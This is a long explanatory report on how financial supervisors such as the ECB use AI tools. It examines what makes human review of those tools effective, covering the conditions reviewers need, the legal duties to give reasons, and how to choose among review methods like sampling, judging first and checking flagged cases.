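# Human oversight of the AI tools that financial supervisors use: what it requires in practice

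## What financial supervisors do and which AI tools they use

Financial supervisors are the public officials who oversee banks, insurers and markets. They work for authorities such as central banks and markets regulators, and try to spot weaknesses in a firm early enough for the firm to fix them. Much of the job is reading statistical returns, board minutes, auditors' reports, internal policies and press coverage. Authorities have long used software, known as suptech, to get through this material. Since ChatGPT brought generative AI (AI that produces text and other content) to a wide public in late 2022, many authorities have added generative AI tools.

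Supervisory authorities usually promise that a person remains in charge when they use AI tools. Machado (2025), a member of the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), gave the ECB's version of this promise in *Artificial intelligence and supervision*: AI supports supervisors in their assessments and does not replace their judgement. How much a supervisor must do to keep the promise depends on which part of the work the tool takes over and on the form of its output.

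### The supervisory cycle

The ECB is a convenient example because it publishes figures on most stages of its work. The ECB and national authorities together supervise the largest banks in the euro area, and a joint team monitors each bank from year to year.

The team starts with the regular returns that banks file in a common European format. The ECB adds one-off requests for data when a particular risk needs a closer look. *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision* (Hoppe, 2025) describes the platform for these requests, CASPER, which checks the figures as the bank enters them and notifies supervisors once the submission is complete. The team then compares the returns with earlier ones and with those of similar banks, uses stress tests (calculations of how much capital the bank would lose in a severe downturn), and arrives at a score and a capital requirement on top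 of the general legal minimum.

A bank's reports about itself can be wrong, so inspectors visit the bank to check. According to its annual report on supervisory activities, the ECB (2026) launched 163 on-site inspections in 2025, plus 77 investigations of the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. When inspectors examine a mortgage portfolio, the bank sends them a file with details of each loan. The inspectors then pick a sample of loans and review the credit files one by one.

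Inspectors then write up what is wrong and the evidence for it. In 2025, for example, they repeatedly found banks with weak methods for recognising that a borrower had become riskier, which can leave a bank with too little set aside for losses. Findings lead to measures, which are recommendations or binding requirements for the bank to fix the problems. Inspections and model investigations produced almost 63% of the ECB's new measures that year. The ECB also took 2,549 formal decisions about particular banks, and 48.8% of these concerned "fit and proper" assessments, in which supervisors judge whether a candidate is suitable for a bank's board or another key post.

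The team then follows up on its findings. Banks can now confirm online that they have fixed minor problems, which leaves supervisors more time for severe ones. If a bank does not fix long-standing deficiencies, supervisors escalate, up to the enforcement measures that the ECB (2025) mentioned when it published that year's review results.

Rules and formulas cover much of this cycle, but not all of it. Suppose the minutes of a bank's board show that the chief executive did most of the talking and that no director voted against a proposal in two years. The directors may be too timid to challenge her, or they may have resolved their disagreements in committee and brought proposals to the board that everyone could accept. Counting speaking turns can't settle which it is, so the supervisor has to judge from interviews, the questions directors asked, and what the board did the last time a business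 line lost money, and then defend the conclusion to the bank. More generally, Machado observes that financial stability has "no well-defined target function to be optimised".

Supervisors also get poor feedback on their work. The ECB says its own effectiveness is hard to evaluate because results may not be visible in any data, may come late, and are influenced by outside events. If a supervisor bases an assessment on a mistaken summary, later events may therefore not reveal the error.

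### Language models, their mistakes, and the human in the loop

A large language model is an AI model that produces and analyses text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It answers a question by making such predictions one after another. This produces fluent prose on almost any subject, but the process does not require comparing a sentence with a source. The model can therefore produce a hallucination, which is a fluent statement that its sources do not support, such as a reference to an article of a regulation that does not exist. Machado calls a wrong but confident answer "outright dangerous" in supervision.

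The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. An authority assembles a set of documents, such as all its regulations and guidance, and software splits them into passages. When a supervisor types a question, the tool finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages, ideally with a citation for each point. The model itself usually isn't retrained, although people often describe such a chatbot as "trained on" the authority's documents.

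The search can still miss a relevant passage, such as an exception in a later amendment, and the model can misstate a passage that the search found. A citation helps the supervisor catch a misstatement but does little to reveal a missing passage, because the answer cites only what the search found.

Some suptech instead uses classical machine learning. These systems learn from past cases with known outcomes, such as transactions that investigators later confirmed as fraud, and give each new case a score. They don't generate text, so they don't hallucinate in the sense above, but their scores can be wrong.

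An AI tool has a "human in the loop" if someone must approve or change its output before it takes effect. For example, a tool may draft a letter to a bank that goes out only after a supervisor signs it off. A tool has a "human on the loop" if it runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a program scans the news all night and sends alerts based on its own criteria.

Neither phrase fits a search or summary tool very well. If a supervisor reads an AI summary of a long report and never opens the report, the summary has shaped the assessment even though nobody has approved anything. This may be partly why Machado wants human understanding and judgement at the heart of any output that materially affects banks, "and not merely 'in the loop'".

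### What the tools hand to the supervisor

Prenio (2025) surveyed authorities in *Starting with the basics*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which is part of the Bank for International Settlements. The paper sorts most of their generative AI applications into three groups: basic document processing, knowledge management and document review.

Document processing is the most mature use of AI in financial supervision. Supervisors use language models to draft and edit inspection reports, decisions and letters. They also use them to summarise and translate news articles and firms' submissions, and to extract key facts from them. They do much of this work with publicly available products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot.

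In practice, knowledge management means search. Supervisors, especially new ones, spend a lot of time looking for the rule that applies, and several authorities are building chatbots that answer questions about their regulations and cite the documents. The citations show where an answer came from, but not why the tool selected those passages over others or whether the answer represents them faithfully. Prenio's report that citations eliminate the "black-box" phenomenon in one such chatbot therefore seems too strong.

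Tools for document review go further and make a first assessment. One authority is developing an application for recovery plans, the documents in which large banks explain how they would restore their finances after a severe shock. It checks whether the required elements are present, classifies them by fixed criteria, gives a rationale and marks points that need a supervisor's attention. Supervisors receive the output as an Excel file and make the final evaluation. Another authority applies a language model to auditors' reports on payment firms, which come as scanned pages, slides or tables. The application grades each firm's compliance by topic, and supervisors use the results to choose whom to examine next and where to consider enforcement. A third is developing an application that uses board minutes to estimate how far each director dominates the discussion and how diverse the opinions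 are. This is close to the judgement about the silent board, but supervisors still have to find out what the silence meant.

Risk flagging falls mostly outside these three groups, although Prenio mentions a few tools that scan websites and social media for developments of interest. Risk-flagging tools produce alerts or rankings, which influence what supervisors look at before any assessment begins. For instance, an ECB application for credit inspections uses machine learning to pick out loan files of particular interest from portfolios that can include millions of borrowers.

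The ECB's own tools cut across these categories.

Athena is the ECB's platform for analysing text. Hoppe describes how inspectors use it when a bank sends many documents during an inspection, often in its national language. Athena translates the documents into English. The inspector then selects the relevant ones, enters a list of questions, and gets answers with the exact sources. The ECB reported in March 2026 that an upgrade with large language models now lets supervisors analyse and summarise text and retrieve information. It also reported that supervisors have separate AI assistants for data queries and document reviews.

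Supervisors use Heimdall for fit and proper assessments, the largest class of ECB decisions. A bank that wants to appoint a director submits a questionnaire about the candidate. Heimdall translates it, highlights relevant passages, flags potential issues against a set of criteria, and gives supervisors access to past assessments for comparison. The officials then judge the candidate. Hoppe credits the tool with helping to cut the average handling time from 109 days in 2023 to 97 days in 2024. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the procedure may account for some of the gain. Handling time also does not measure whether problems in the questionnaires were missed.

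Delphi, the risk-flagging tool of the set, gathers market indicators and news about each bank in one dashboard. In May 2025 the ECB was still working on it and planned to add alerts from social media. By October, Machado described social media information as part of the dashboard. Delphi gives supervisors an early sign that something may be happening at a bank, but they still have to find the explanation.

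Medusa, which is used in the later stages of the cycle, brings together the documents on supervisory findings and measures, and gives inspectors and supervisors search results, reports, charts and statistics about them. Agora is a "data lake", a common store for the figures that supervisors use, which lets them combine datasets without copying data between systems. It is mainly infrastructure, but it uses AI to let supervisors request data in plain English instead of writing a database query. The ECB's accounts differ on when this began. Hoppe wrote in May 2025 as if users could already do it, while Machado in October expected it "soon".

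### How many authorities use them

Three surveys give a rough picture of how supervisors use AI. For one of them, Prenio received answers from 42 authorities between January and March 2025. Of these, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, including 12 that were already using it. In most of the 12, supervisors could choose whether to use the tool. Only one authority had an application that staff needed to complete a supervisory process.

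*Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* gives the 2026 results of a yearly benchmark by the trade publication Central Banking, covering 35 institutions. Of these, 25.7% reported no use of AI, which implies that 74.3% used it, up from 24.2% a year earlier. The most common use was summarising. The broadest survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, covers 130 authorities. Of these, 8% reported very limited AI use or none, 40% were exploring it, 33% were piloting it, 18% were scaling it up and 2% described it as transforming their work.

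| Survey | Period | Respondents | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prenio | January to March 2025 | 42 authorities | Generative AI for supervision, from experiments onwards | 76% |
| Prenio | January to March 2025 | 42 authorities | Generative AI for supervision, in use | 29% |
| Central Banking | 2026 benchmark | 35 institutions | Any AI use for supervision | 74% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025 to January 2026 | 130 authorities | AI across the authority's work, from pilots onwards | 52% |
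| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025 to January 2026 | 108 authorities | AI in supervision and inspection processes, from pilots onwards | 24% |

This table is not reliable evidence of a trend, partly because the surveys had different respondents. Prenio asked members of a network for exchanging experience with suptech, who are presumably keener on it than most. The Cambridge researchers recruited volunteers through partner organisations, and their sample included some finance ministries and data and competition regulators. In a group of 35, each institution changes the result by almost three percentage points, so the jump in Central Banking's figure may partly reflect which institutions answered each year.

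Survey results depend even more on what counts as using AI. In Prenio's data, the share of authorities using AI is 29% without experiments and 76% with them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 26 of 108 authorities had AI in their supervision and inspection processes, but 21 of those were still piloting it and only five had fully deployed it. "AI" may mean a chatbot or a fraud-scoring system that an authority has run for a decade. All of these surveys also count authorities rather than people, so a central bank counts as a user even if only one team uses AI.

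The same problem probably explains why two surveys seem to disagree about richer and poorer countries. Prenio saw no marked difference between them in generative AI activity, but in the Cambridge survey 33% of authorities in advanced economies had reached the scaling stage or beyond, compared with 10% elsewhere. World Bank staff, in a contribution to the Cambridge report, describe emerging and developing economies where officials widely use basic generative AI for drafting and summarising, but few authorities use AI for core supervisory tasks. An authority that uses AI only for drafting and summarising would appear active in Prenio's survey but at an early stage in the Cambridge survey.

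Estimates differ even more for AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. The Cambridge survey found that 28% of authorities were piloting or using them, while S&P Global reports that only a handful of supervisors are testing low-risk applications.

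## What makes a supervisor's oversight effective

An authority can truthfully say that a person reviews every AI output even if the reviews never catch a mistake. Mondaq's *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One* points out that a promise of human review does not specify what the reviewer sees, how much time they have, or whether they can reject the output without penalty.

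The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions such as the ECB handle personal data, uses a stricter standard in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls oversight effective if the human's involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. A review that never corrects a wrong output fails this standard, even if the authority has documented the review well.

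Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS says effective oversight requires a reviewer with a means of intervening, relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. It adds that organisations should provide training and enough time. The EDPS was writing about automated decisions on individuals, such as benefit claims, and it offers no legal interpretation. But most of its argument is about reviewers rather than claimants, so it should also apply to supervisors who check AI output about banks.

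To oversee an AI tool effectively, a reviewer needs the evidence, an understanding of the tool's limits, time, authority to override the tool, a reason to use that authority, and an explanation of the decision that does not cite the tool.

### How oversight fails when one condition is missing

Suppose a bank sends 300 pages of documents during an inspection. An AI tool drafts a finding that the bank has no rule for treating borrowers as riskier once they fall 30 days behind on payments. The finding is wrong because the rule is in an annex, which the bank sent as a scan that the tool could not read. A supervisor has to review the draft before it goes into the inspection report.

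If the supervisor receives only the draft and the passages it cites, she can't discover the mistake, because the passages exist and the draft quotes them correctly. She needs the whole set of documents, including those the tool did not cite. This goes beyond Machado's recommendation that the evidence behind an ECB tool's answer should always be "just one click away".

An explanation from the tool would not replace the documents. The EDPS warns that a simple explanation can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, as happened in an experiment with 220 clinicians. A language model's explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

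Even with every document in front of her, the supervisor may not open the annex. If she believes that the tool has read everything, the missing rule looks like a weakness at the bank. Her knowledge of banking won't correct this, because she needs to know that this particular tool skips scanned pages. She also can't count on a warning. The EDPS notes that a system may have no mechanism for handing unusual cases to a human, though people often assume it will do so. One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and made particularly worrying errors on rare cancers and atypical patients. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors. Many of the doctors did not understand the system well enough to challenge it, but they also lacked time and tools, so the case does not show the effect of poor understanding alone.

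Authorities often adopt these tools to save time, so they can easily, if unintentionally, leave the reviewer too little of it. A supervisor who knows about the scans still has to read them. If the work plan gives her twenty minutes for the draft, she will probably check a few quotations and stop. How long a proper check takes depends on the claim. Checking a date in a bank's letter takes seconds, but checking that a rule does not exist means reading every place where it could be.

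If she does find the rule, she also needs the authority to strike out the finding. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A financial authority could create a milder version of this problem without prohibiting overrides. If approving a draft takes one click but changing it takes a written justification and a second signature, reviewers will rarely use their formal authority to change it.

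Australia's Robodebt scheme is close to a case in which staff had everything they needed to override a system except an incentive to do so. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff could in theory override the system and understood it well enough to do so, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Many employees processed the notices without a proper review.

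Financial supervisors work to deadlines, and the ECB reports how many days it takes to assess a candidate for a bank's board. If an authority praises teams for faster assessments but never counts the problems they found, it gives them a reason to accept whatever the tool highlights. Fear of blame can also discourage supervisors from overriding the tool, because overriding a correct warning is a visible personal mistake, while accepting a false one follows the procedure. The EDPS therefore argues that reviewers must be able to override a system without fear of consequences, and that organisations should not make them scapegoats when the system fails.

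A supervisor can meet every other condition for effective oversight and still be unable to explain her decision. Suppose a tool gives a bank's mortgage book a risk score of 8 out of 10. The supervisor looks at some loan files, finds the score plausible and approves it. When the bank asks for the grounds, she can only repeat the score, so the bank has nothing specific to dispute and she can't defend her decision. She would need to give reasons based on facts about the bank, for instance that 12 of the 40 files she opened had no recent property valuation. Having to write these reasons down would also show her whether she has any of her own.

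None of the six makes up for the lack of another. More training does not help a reviewer who has no time, and a reviewer with plenty of time gains little from rereading a draft without its sources. Even reviewers who have all six still miss errors through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

Meeting every condition for every output would be excessive. Under the EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention, which DLA Piper notes is addressed to EU institutions, oversight should be proportionate to the risk, with more formal processes where the risk is high. A rough translation of a newspaper article needs much less oversight than a finding. The six conditions matter most for material outputs, meaning those that can affect how an authority assesses or treats a supervised firm.

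A tool that only makes recommendations still needs oversight. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated how likely suspects were to reoffend. Officers kept the final decision but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the rating. Where people rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS wants organisations to treat it as if it were operating autonomously. By that logic, a ranking that in practice determines which banks are inspected needs as much oversight as a tool that drafts findings.

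### Legal grounds for oversight

The explanation condition has the firmest legal basis. Under the EU regulation that gives the ECB its supervisory powers, the ECB must normally let a bank comment before making a decision, may rely only on objections the bank could comment on, and must state its reasons. The ECB's procedural rules require these reasons to include the material facts and legal grounds. A score can help a supervisor find the material facts, but it does not contain them.

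EU courts enforce supervisors' duty to explain their decisions. In July 2020 the General Court annulled fines that the ECB had imposed on the French bank Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries, because the ECB had not adequately explained how it arrived at the amounts. The case did not involve AI, but an unexplained risk score would have much the same defect, because the bank could not tell what produced it.

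Supervised firms can also have decisions reopened. A bank can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to examine a decision, or challenge it in the EU courts. UK firms can refer many of their authorities' decisions to an independent tribunal. In the United States, a 1994 law requires the federal banking agencies to run an independent internal appeals process for material supervisory determinations, such as examination ratings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has proposed new rules for its appeals process (Federal Register, 2026). In all three places, someone outside the original team may have to reconstruct the decision months later, and a log entry showing only that a supervisor clicked "approve" would not help them much.

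These rights protect firms against decisions they dislike. If a tool wrongly ranks a weak bank as safe and supervisors therefore don't inspect it, the bank has no decision to appeal and no wish to complain. Legal challenges can expose false alarms, but the authority has to look for missed risks itself because such challenges will rarely reveal them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, among other things, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the systems operate.

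The two articles cover much of the list of six, but they cover time only if "support" includes it, and neither addresses whether the reviewer has a reason to object. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, likewise concludes that EU law falls short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

For financial supervisors, the bigger limitation is that both articles apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, pricing their life and health insurance, and recruiting staff, but not bank supervision. The Act's preamble also says that systems which EU law provides for calculating banks' capital requirements, or for detecting fraud in financial services, should not count as high-risk. This fits Machado's statement that most of the ECB's uses,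 such as search, classification and translation, fall outside the highest risk categories. He adds that they are "not trivial" and still require good governance.

"Most" allows for exceptions, but Machado does not name any. At the ECB, tools for fit and proper assessments seem to be the closest case, because they process information about a named person whose appointment depends on the result. The Act's high-risk list covers AI that evaluates job candidates, but the ECB is not the employer, and the Act exempts systems that only prepare an assessment, unless they profile people. A tool that translates a questionnaire and highlights passages is therefore probably not high-risk, but that would be harder to argue for one that scored candidates. A markets regulator with powers to investigate crimes would also have to check the list's entries on law enforcement.

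Most duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which hardly concern financial supervisors. Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not bind authorities until December 2027, even if one of their tools is high-risk.

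Existing data protection law protects only individuals, and generally gives them a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A candidate for a bank's board can invoke this right, but the bank can't. For routine assessments of banks, the binding standard therefore comes mainly from the duty to give reasons, and authorities have to cover the rest with internal rules. The ECB, for example, requires every AI use case, including prototypes, to pass an internal operational risk assessment.

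### How three authorities word the requirement

The ECB's demand for more than a human "in the loop" is the most ambitious of the three. Machado also says that explainability is "not optional" and calls for a culture of "respectful mutual challenge", which at least touches on whether staff have a reason to object. His wording rules out unthinking approval, but it is less helpful for establishing whether a supervisor's judgement was at the heart of a particular letter.

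Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies for the World Bank report *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision*. They concluded that supervisors should keep final authority over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain their rationale. Final authority is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because a supervisor can hold it without having seen any evidence. One can check whether she can explain a decision by asking for her rationale. But a rationale proves little if she copied it from the tool, so she has to be able to justify the decision without relying on the tool.

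The most practical test comes from a framework about banks' use of AI. The OCC issued it on 4 November 2026 for its examiners, who inspect national banks. According to the National Law Review's summary, a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt what the system does. Someone who merely clicks a button may not provide meaningful oversight. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) also emphasises the practical ability to intervene before an action has consequences.

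These four requirements match four of the six conditions fairly closely if "capacity" includes time. They leave out the reviewer's incentives, which were the weak point in Robodebt. The framework deals with explanation separately, as one of seven factors examiners may use to sort AI uses into four risk tiers. The others are the decision's consequences, its reversibility, the impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, data sensitivity, and provenance. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the explanation factor as whether one can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal obligations.

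Technical sophistication is not among the seven. The OCC gives the example that a simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Similarly, at an authority, a basic program that automatically sends banks demands for information would deserve more attention than a powerful model that summarises the news.

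The framework creates no new requirements for banks and does not cover the OCC's own tools, so an authority that applies the test to itself is using it outside its scope. This seems reasonable, since an examiner who asks whether a bank's reviewers can really reject an output should expect the bank to ask the same in return. The question already applies to the OCC, which notes that it prepared the framework "with the assistance of SI".

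### Checking outputs or answering for the process

Officials at the Bank of England and an international regulatory body have warned that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on Risk.net. The officials want financial institutions to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as institutions would have done before generative AI.

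Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a June 2026 speech that relying on a human in the loop for all the actions of AI agents is "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. She was objecting to relying on a human for every action, which is compatible with human approval of the actions that matter most.

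Banks and insurers made similar points at three roundtables the Bank of England held in late 2025. The Bank's summary (Bank of England, 2026) records that the rise of AI agents "challenged" the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. They may be right, but they pay for the human reviews and so have an interest in needing fewer of them, which is a reason not to count their view as independent support for the officials' view.

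These statements are all about supervised firms, but the argument behind them applies equally to authorities. Its strongest part concerns errors that no single review can reveal. Suppose a tool slightly understates the problems of banks that submit documents in Portuguese. Each summary looks reasonable by itself and each reviewer sees only a few, so only someone who compares results across banks and languages would notice the pattern. Reviewers also don't choose which documents the tool can search, and they may not hear that a vendor has replaced the underlying model. Nor can they decide that the tool is too unreliable to use at all. An official needs the power to make these decisions and must answer for them.

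The EDPS also observes that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect reviewers to catch its errors. Naming a person who answers for the process makes it harder to skimp on testing, provided that the person must also show test results.

Individual review is still necessary despite this objection. Suppose an authority uses a tool to draft 1,000 letters a year, and tests show that 2% contain a serious error. The responsible official can expect about 20 bad letters but doesn't know which ones they are. If a letter would require a bank to raise more capital, someone has to check it against that bank's documents before it goes out. The duty to give reasons also supports individual review, because it applies to each decision. A bank that challenges a finding is entitled to the facts about its own loans, so the authority can't respond by citing the tool's average accuracy.

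Responsibility for the process can also become a formality. An official who signs off on a tool without seeing how it performed, or who would face trouble for withdrawing it, is no better placed to exercise oversight than the supervisor who never received the annex. The six conditions apply to that official too, but the relevant evidence is the tool's performance across many cases.

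## Choosing tasks for the tool and the form of human review

Authorities cannot give every AI output a reviewer with all the evidence and plenty of time, so they have to choose which tasks to hand to a tool and how closely people will check the results. They should make these choices together, because a task may be safe to hand over if someone checks every output but unsafe if someone checks only one in fifty.

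One common approach is to keep professional judgement for people and give the rest to machines. In the World Bank paper *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025) list collecting, validating, cross-checking and requesting data as routine work that supervisors must finish before they can interpret a trend or decide how to react. They expect AI to run some of these processes from end to end, while humans keep making all critical decisions. This is a reasonable start, but errors in routine tasks can still do damage. If a validation program rejects a correct figure, the bank complains and someone fixes it, but a wrong figure that the program accepts can distort the bank's score for a year.

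### Four questions to ask of each task

An authority can start by asking how much harm an error would do, which depends more on how supervisors use the output than on the tool. A wrong summary of a news article does little harm if a supervisor reads it as background, but a lot if the supervisor relies on it to conclude that a director is under criminal investigation.

*Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (Bank for International Settlements, 2025) recommends classifying AI projects by the sensitivity of the information that the model learns from, reads and produces. This helps to prevent leaks but is a poor guide to the harm that a tool's mistakes could cause. A chatbot that searches published regulations handles no confidential information, yet if it misses an exemption, a supervisor may demand something from a bank that the law does not require.

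It also matters whether the authority can undo an error and would notice it in time to do so. A bad paragraph in a draft does almost no harm once a supervisor deletes it, but a published sanction can hurt a firm's reputation even if a court later annuls it. An authority that wrongly skipped a weak bank may not notice the error until the bank is in trouble.

A tool saves time only if checking its output takes less work than doing the task. The BIS report says that central banks should treat AI results as drafts for expert review, and that this review is often a new activity. An authority should therefore subtract the reviewers' hours from any time the tool saves. It should also ask who can do the checking. A supervisor who reads Finnish can quickly check an English translation of a Finnish questionnaire, but a supervisor who doesn't would find it almost impossible.

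Finally, the authority should ask whether the task requires a judgement it must answer for, such as whether a candidate is fit to run a bank. A tool can still do some of the preparation. Machado stresses that Heimdall, the ECB's tool for these assessments, "does not decide". But preparation can itself involve judgement, since a tool that selects passages to highlight influences what the supervisor considers. It therefore helps to split a task into steps, such as translating, highlighting and assessing, and ask all four questions about each step.

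Adding up the answers as points would be a mistake. *AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities*, an IMF working paper by Bains, Conde and colleagues (2025), suggests a scoring system, but its purpose is to predict whether an AI project will succeed. A project earns one point for each condition it meets: the authority has valuable and rare data, employees can use the data to create solutions, the technology can deliver the solution, and the solution complies with laws and ethics. A project with four points will probably succeed, one with three needs critical adjustments, and one with none should stop immediately.

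This helps filter out weak proposals, but a project that fails only on law and ethics gets three points, the same as one that fails only on technology. The system also doesn't account for what happens when a working tool gives a wrong answer.

The four questions about error, reversibility, checking and judgement are better applied as separate tests. If the authority must answer for a judgement, a person has to make it, however easy it would be to check the tool's output. A task needs the most demanding review if it could cause serious harm that nobody would notice in time. If checking the output takes as much work as doing the task, the authority should normally leave the task with people, unless the tool finds things that people miss.

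### Forms of review and the errors they miss

Checking every output makes sense when there are few outputs and each one has consequences. The reviewer compares the draft with its sources and can correct misquotations, wrong figures and unsupported claims before they do harm. She can still miss omissions if she doesn't also read what the tool didn't cite, and she can miss slight biases that show only across many cases.

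The other problem is volume. If a tool produces 200 outputs a week and a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking them all takes 50 hours, which is more than one person's working week. A single reviewer will therefore skim. Only some outputs will get a proper check, and the authority won't have chosen which ones, but its records will still show that someone reviewed everything.

A supervisor can instead read the bank's plan and write down her conclusions before she opens the tool's assessment. The tool then can't influence her first view, and she can re-examine the points where the two assessments differ, including anything that one of them omits. She has to write her view down before the tool's answer appears on her screen, because under time pressure it is tempting to look at the answer first.

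A supervisor who makes her own judgment before seeing the tool's output does better work but saves no time, because she does the whole task and then compares the results. Machado says that the main gain from the ECB's early tools has been quality more than time, and an authority that shares this view should be willing to spend some hours this way. In a quicker version, the supervisor notes only her three main concerns before she opens the tool's list.

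Judging first fails when the supervisor and the tool make the same mistake, for instance because the bank's account is misleading. Machado worries about banks using AI to draft their submissions and supervisors using AI to review them, while the real risks stay hidden. He recommends sampling raw data, comparing the bank's narrative with independent indicators, and questioning "anything that looks too neat". Supervisors need these checks under every form of review, because an output can match the bank's documents even when the documents are wrong.

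For large numbers of similar, low-stakes outputs, checking a random sample is usually enough. It gives an estimate of how often the tool is wrong and can show whether it is getting worse. It doesn't correct errors in unchecked outputs, and a small sample can easily contain no errors even when the tool makes some. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong and reviewers check *n* of them at random, the chance that they find no errors is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1% and a sample of 50, that chance is about 60%. Reviewers would need to check roughly 300 outputs to reduce it to 5%. If errors are concentrated in scanned documents or in one language, reviewers should sample those groups separately.

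The last option is to check only what the tool flags, which can be the only practical choice when there is too much material for supervisors to read in full. Boeddu and colleagues describe ADAM, a tool at Brazil's central bank that can analyse up to three million credit exposures and looks for those where a bank may have recognised too little in expected losses. Supervisors then examine the results further.

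Reviewers who see only the flagged cases can correct false alarms but not misses. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 loan files contain a serious problem, and the tool flags 60 files, 40 of them correctly. Reviewers will find the 20 false alarms and may conclude that the tool is overcautious, but they won't see the ten bad files among the 940 it didn't flag. If they also checked 100 of those 940 at random, they would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten.

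Some tools flag their own uncertain answers rather than problems at a firm. Checking only the flagged answers has a similar weakness, because a tool can fail to flag an answer that is wrong.

### Six tasks worked through

The table below applies the four questions to six tasks. It is an illustration, not the policy of any authority. The answers would change with the tool, the firm and how the output is used.

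| Task | Harm from an error | Can the authority undo it? | Cost of checking | Judgement it must answer for? | Form of review | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a candidate's questionnaire | Moderate | Yes, before the decision | Low for someone who reads both languages | No | Random sample, plus every passage the assessment relies on | Most sentences don't affect the outcome, but one about a past conviction could |
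| Summarising news | Usually low | Usually | Low: open the article | No | Random sample | There are many items, and supervisors can open any article that matters |
| Answering a question on rules | Low for orientation, high in a letter to a bank | Yes, until the bank acts on it | Low for a citation, high for a missing exception | Yes, if the rule needs interpreting | Check every answer that will go into a letter or decision | A correct citation does not show that the answer is complete |
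| Checking a recovery plan | High | Only if someone notices before a crisis | Low for elements found, higher for elements reported missing | Yes: would the plan work? | Check every finding on required elements; judge first on whether the plan is credible | A plan can contain every element and still be unrealistic |
| Ranking firms for inspection | High if a weak firm ranks low | Often too late | Very high: it may take an inspection | Yes | Judge first, and inspect some low-ranked firms at random | Nobody sees the misses if inspectors visit only the top of the list |
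| Drafting a sanction | Very high | Hardly, after publication | High: every fact against the file | Yes | Officials decide on the breach and penalty first, then check every sentence of the draft | The authority must defend each fact and reason, possibly in court |

Assessing a recovery plan is the clearest case for splitting a task. Prenio points out that some authorities already use standardised templates for these assessments, which help to guide the AI because the plans vary so much. A template works well for checking whether a plan names the options for raising capital. It is much less help in judging whether investors would buy the bank's shares during a crisis, so a supervisor should form her own view on that before she sees the tool's rationale.

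The form of review is harder to choose for questions about rules because supervisors may use the answers in ways that nobody planned. Prenio suggests that authorities may worry less about hallucinations when a tool is only an optional reference. That is sensible as long as the answer is used only as a reference. Once a supervisor pastes it into an email to a bank, it needs the same check as any other statement of the authority's position, even though the tool hasn't changed.

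AI could help much more with one of the two most consequential tasks in the table than with the other. An authority may issue only a few sanctions a year, so a drafting tool would save little time. Ranking firms could be much more valuable. Dohotaru and colleagues consider AI's potential to identify high-risk activities its most important contribution, because it would let authorities send scarce staff where they are most needed. They are probably right about the potential, but errors in the ranking are also among the hardest to notice, so the benefit is a good reason to pay for random inspections of low-ranked firms.

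### How authorities choose in practice

The ECB began several years ago by asking all the relevant business areas for ideas. It received more than 100, grouped them into use cases and, according to Machado, gave priority to "those with real benefits". In 2023 it also collected more than 40 potential uses of generative AI from supervisors and developed several proofs of concept, small trial versions that show whether an idea can work. Senior management set the overall direction and created a steering committee. Boeddu and colleagues report that mixed teams of supervisors, IT experts, statisticians and outside consultants then developed individual tools.

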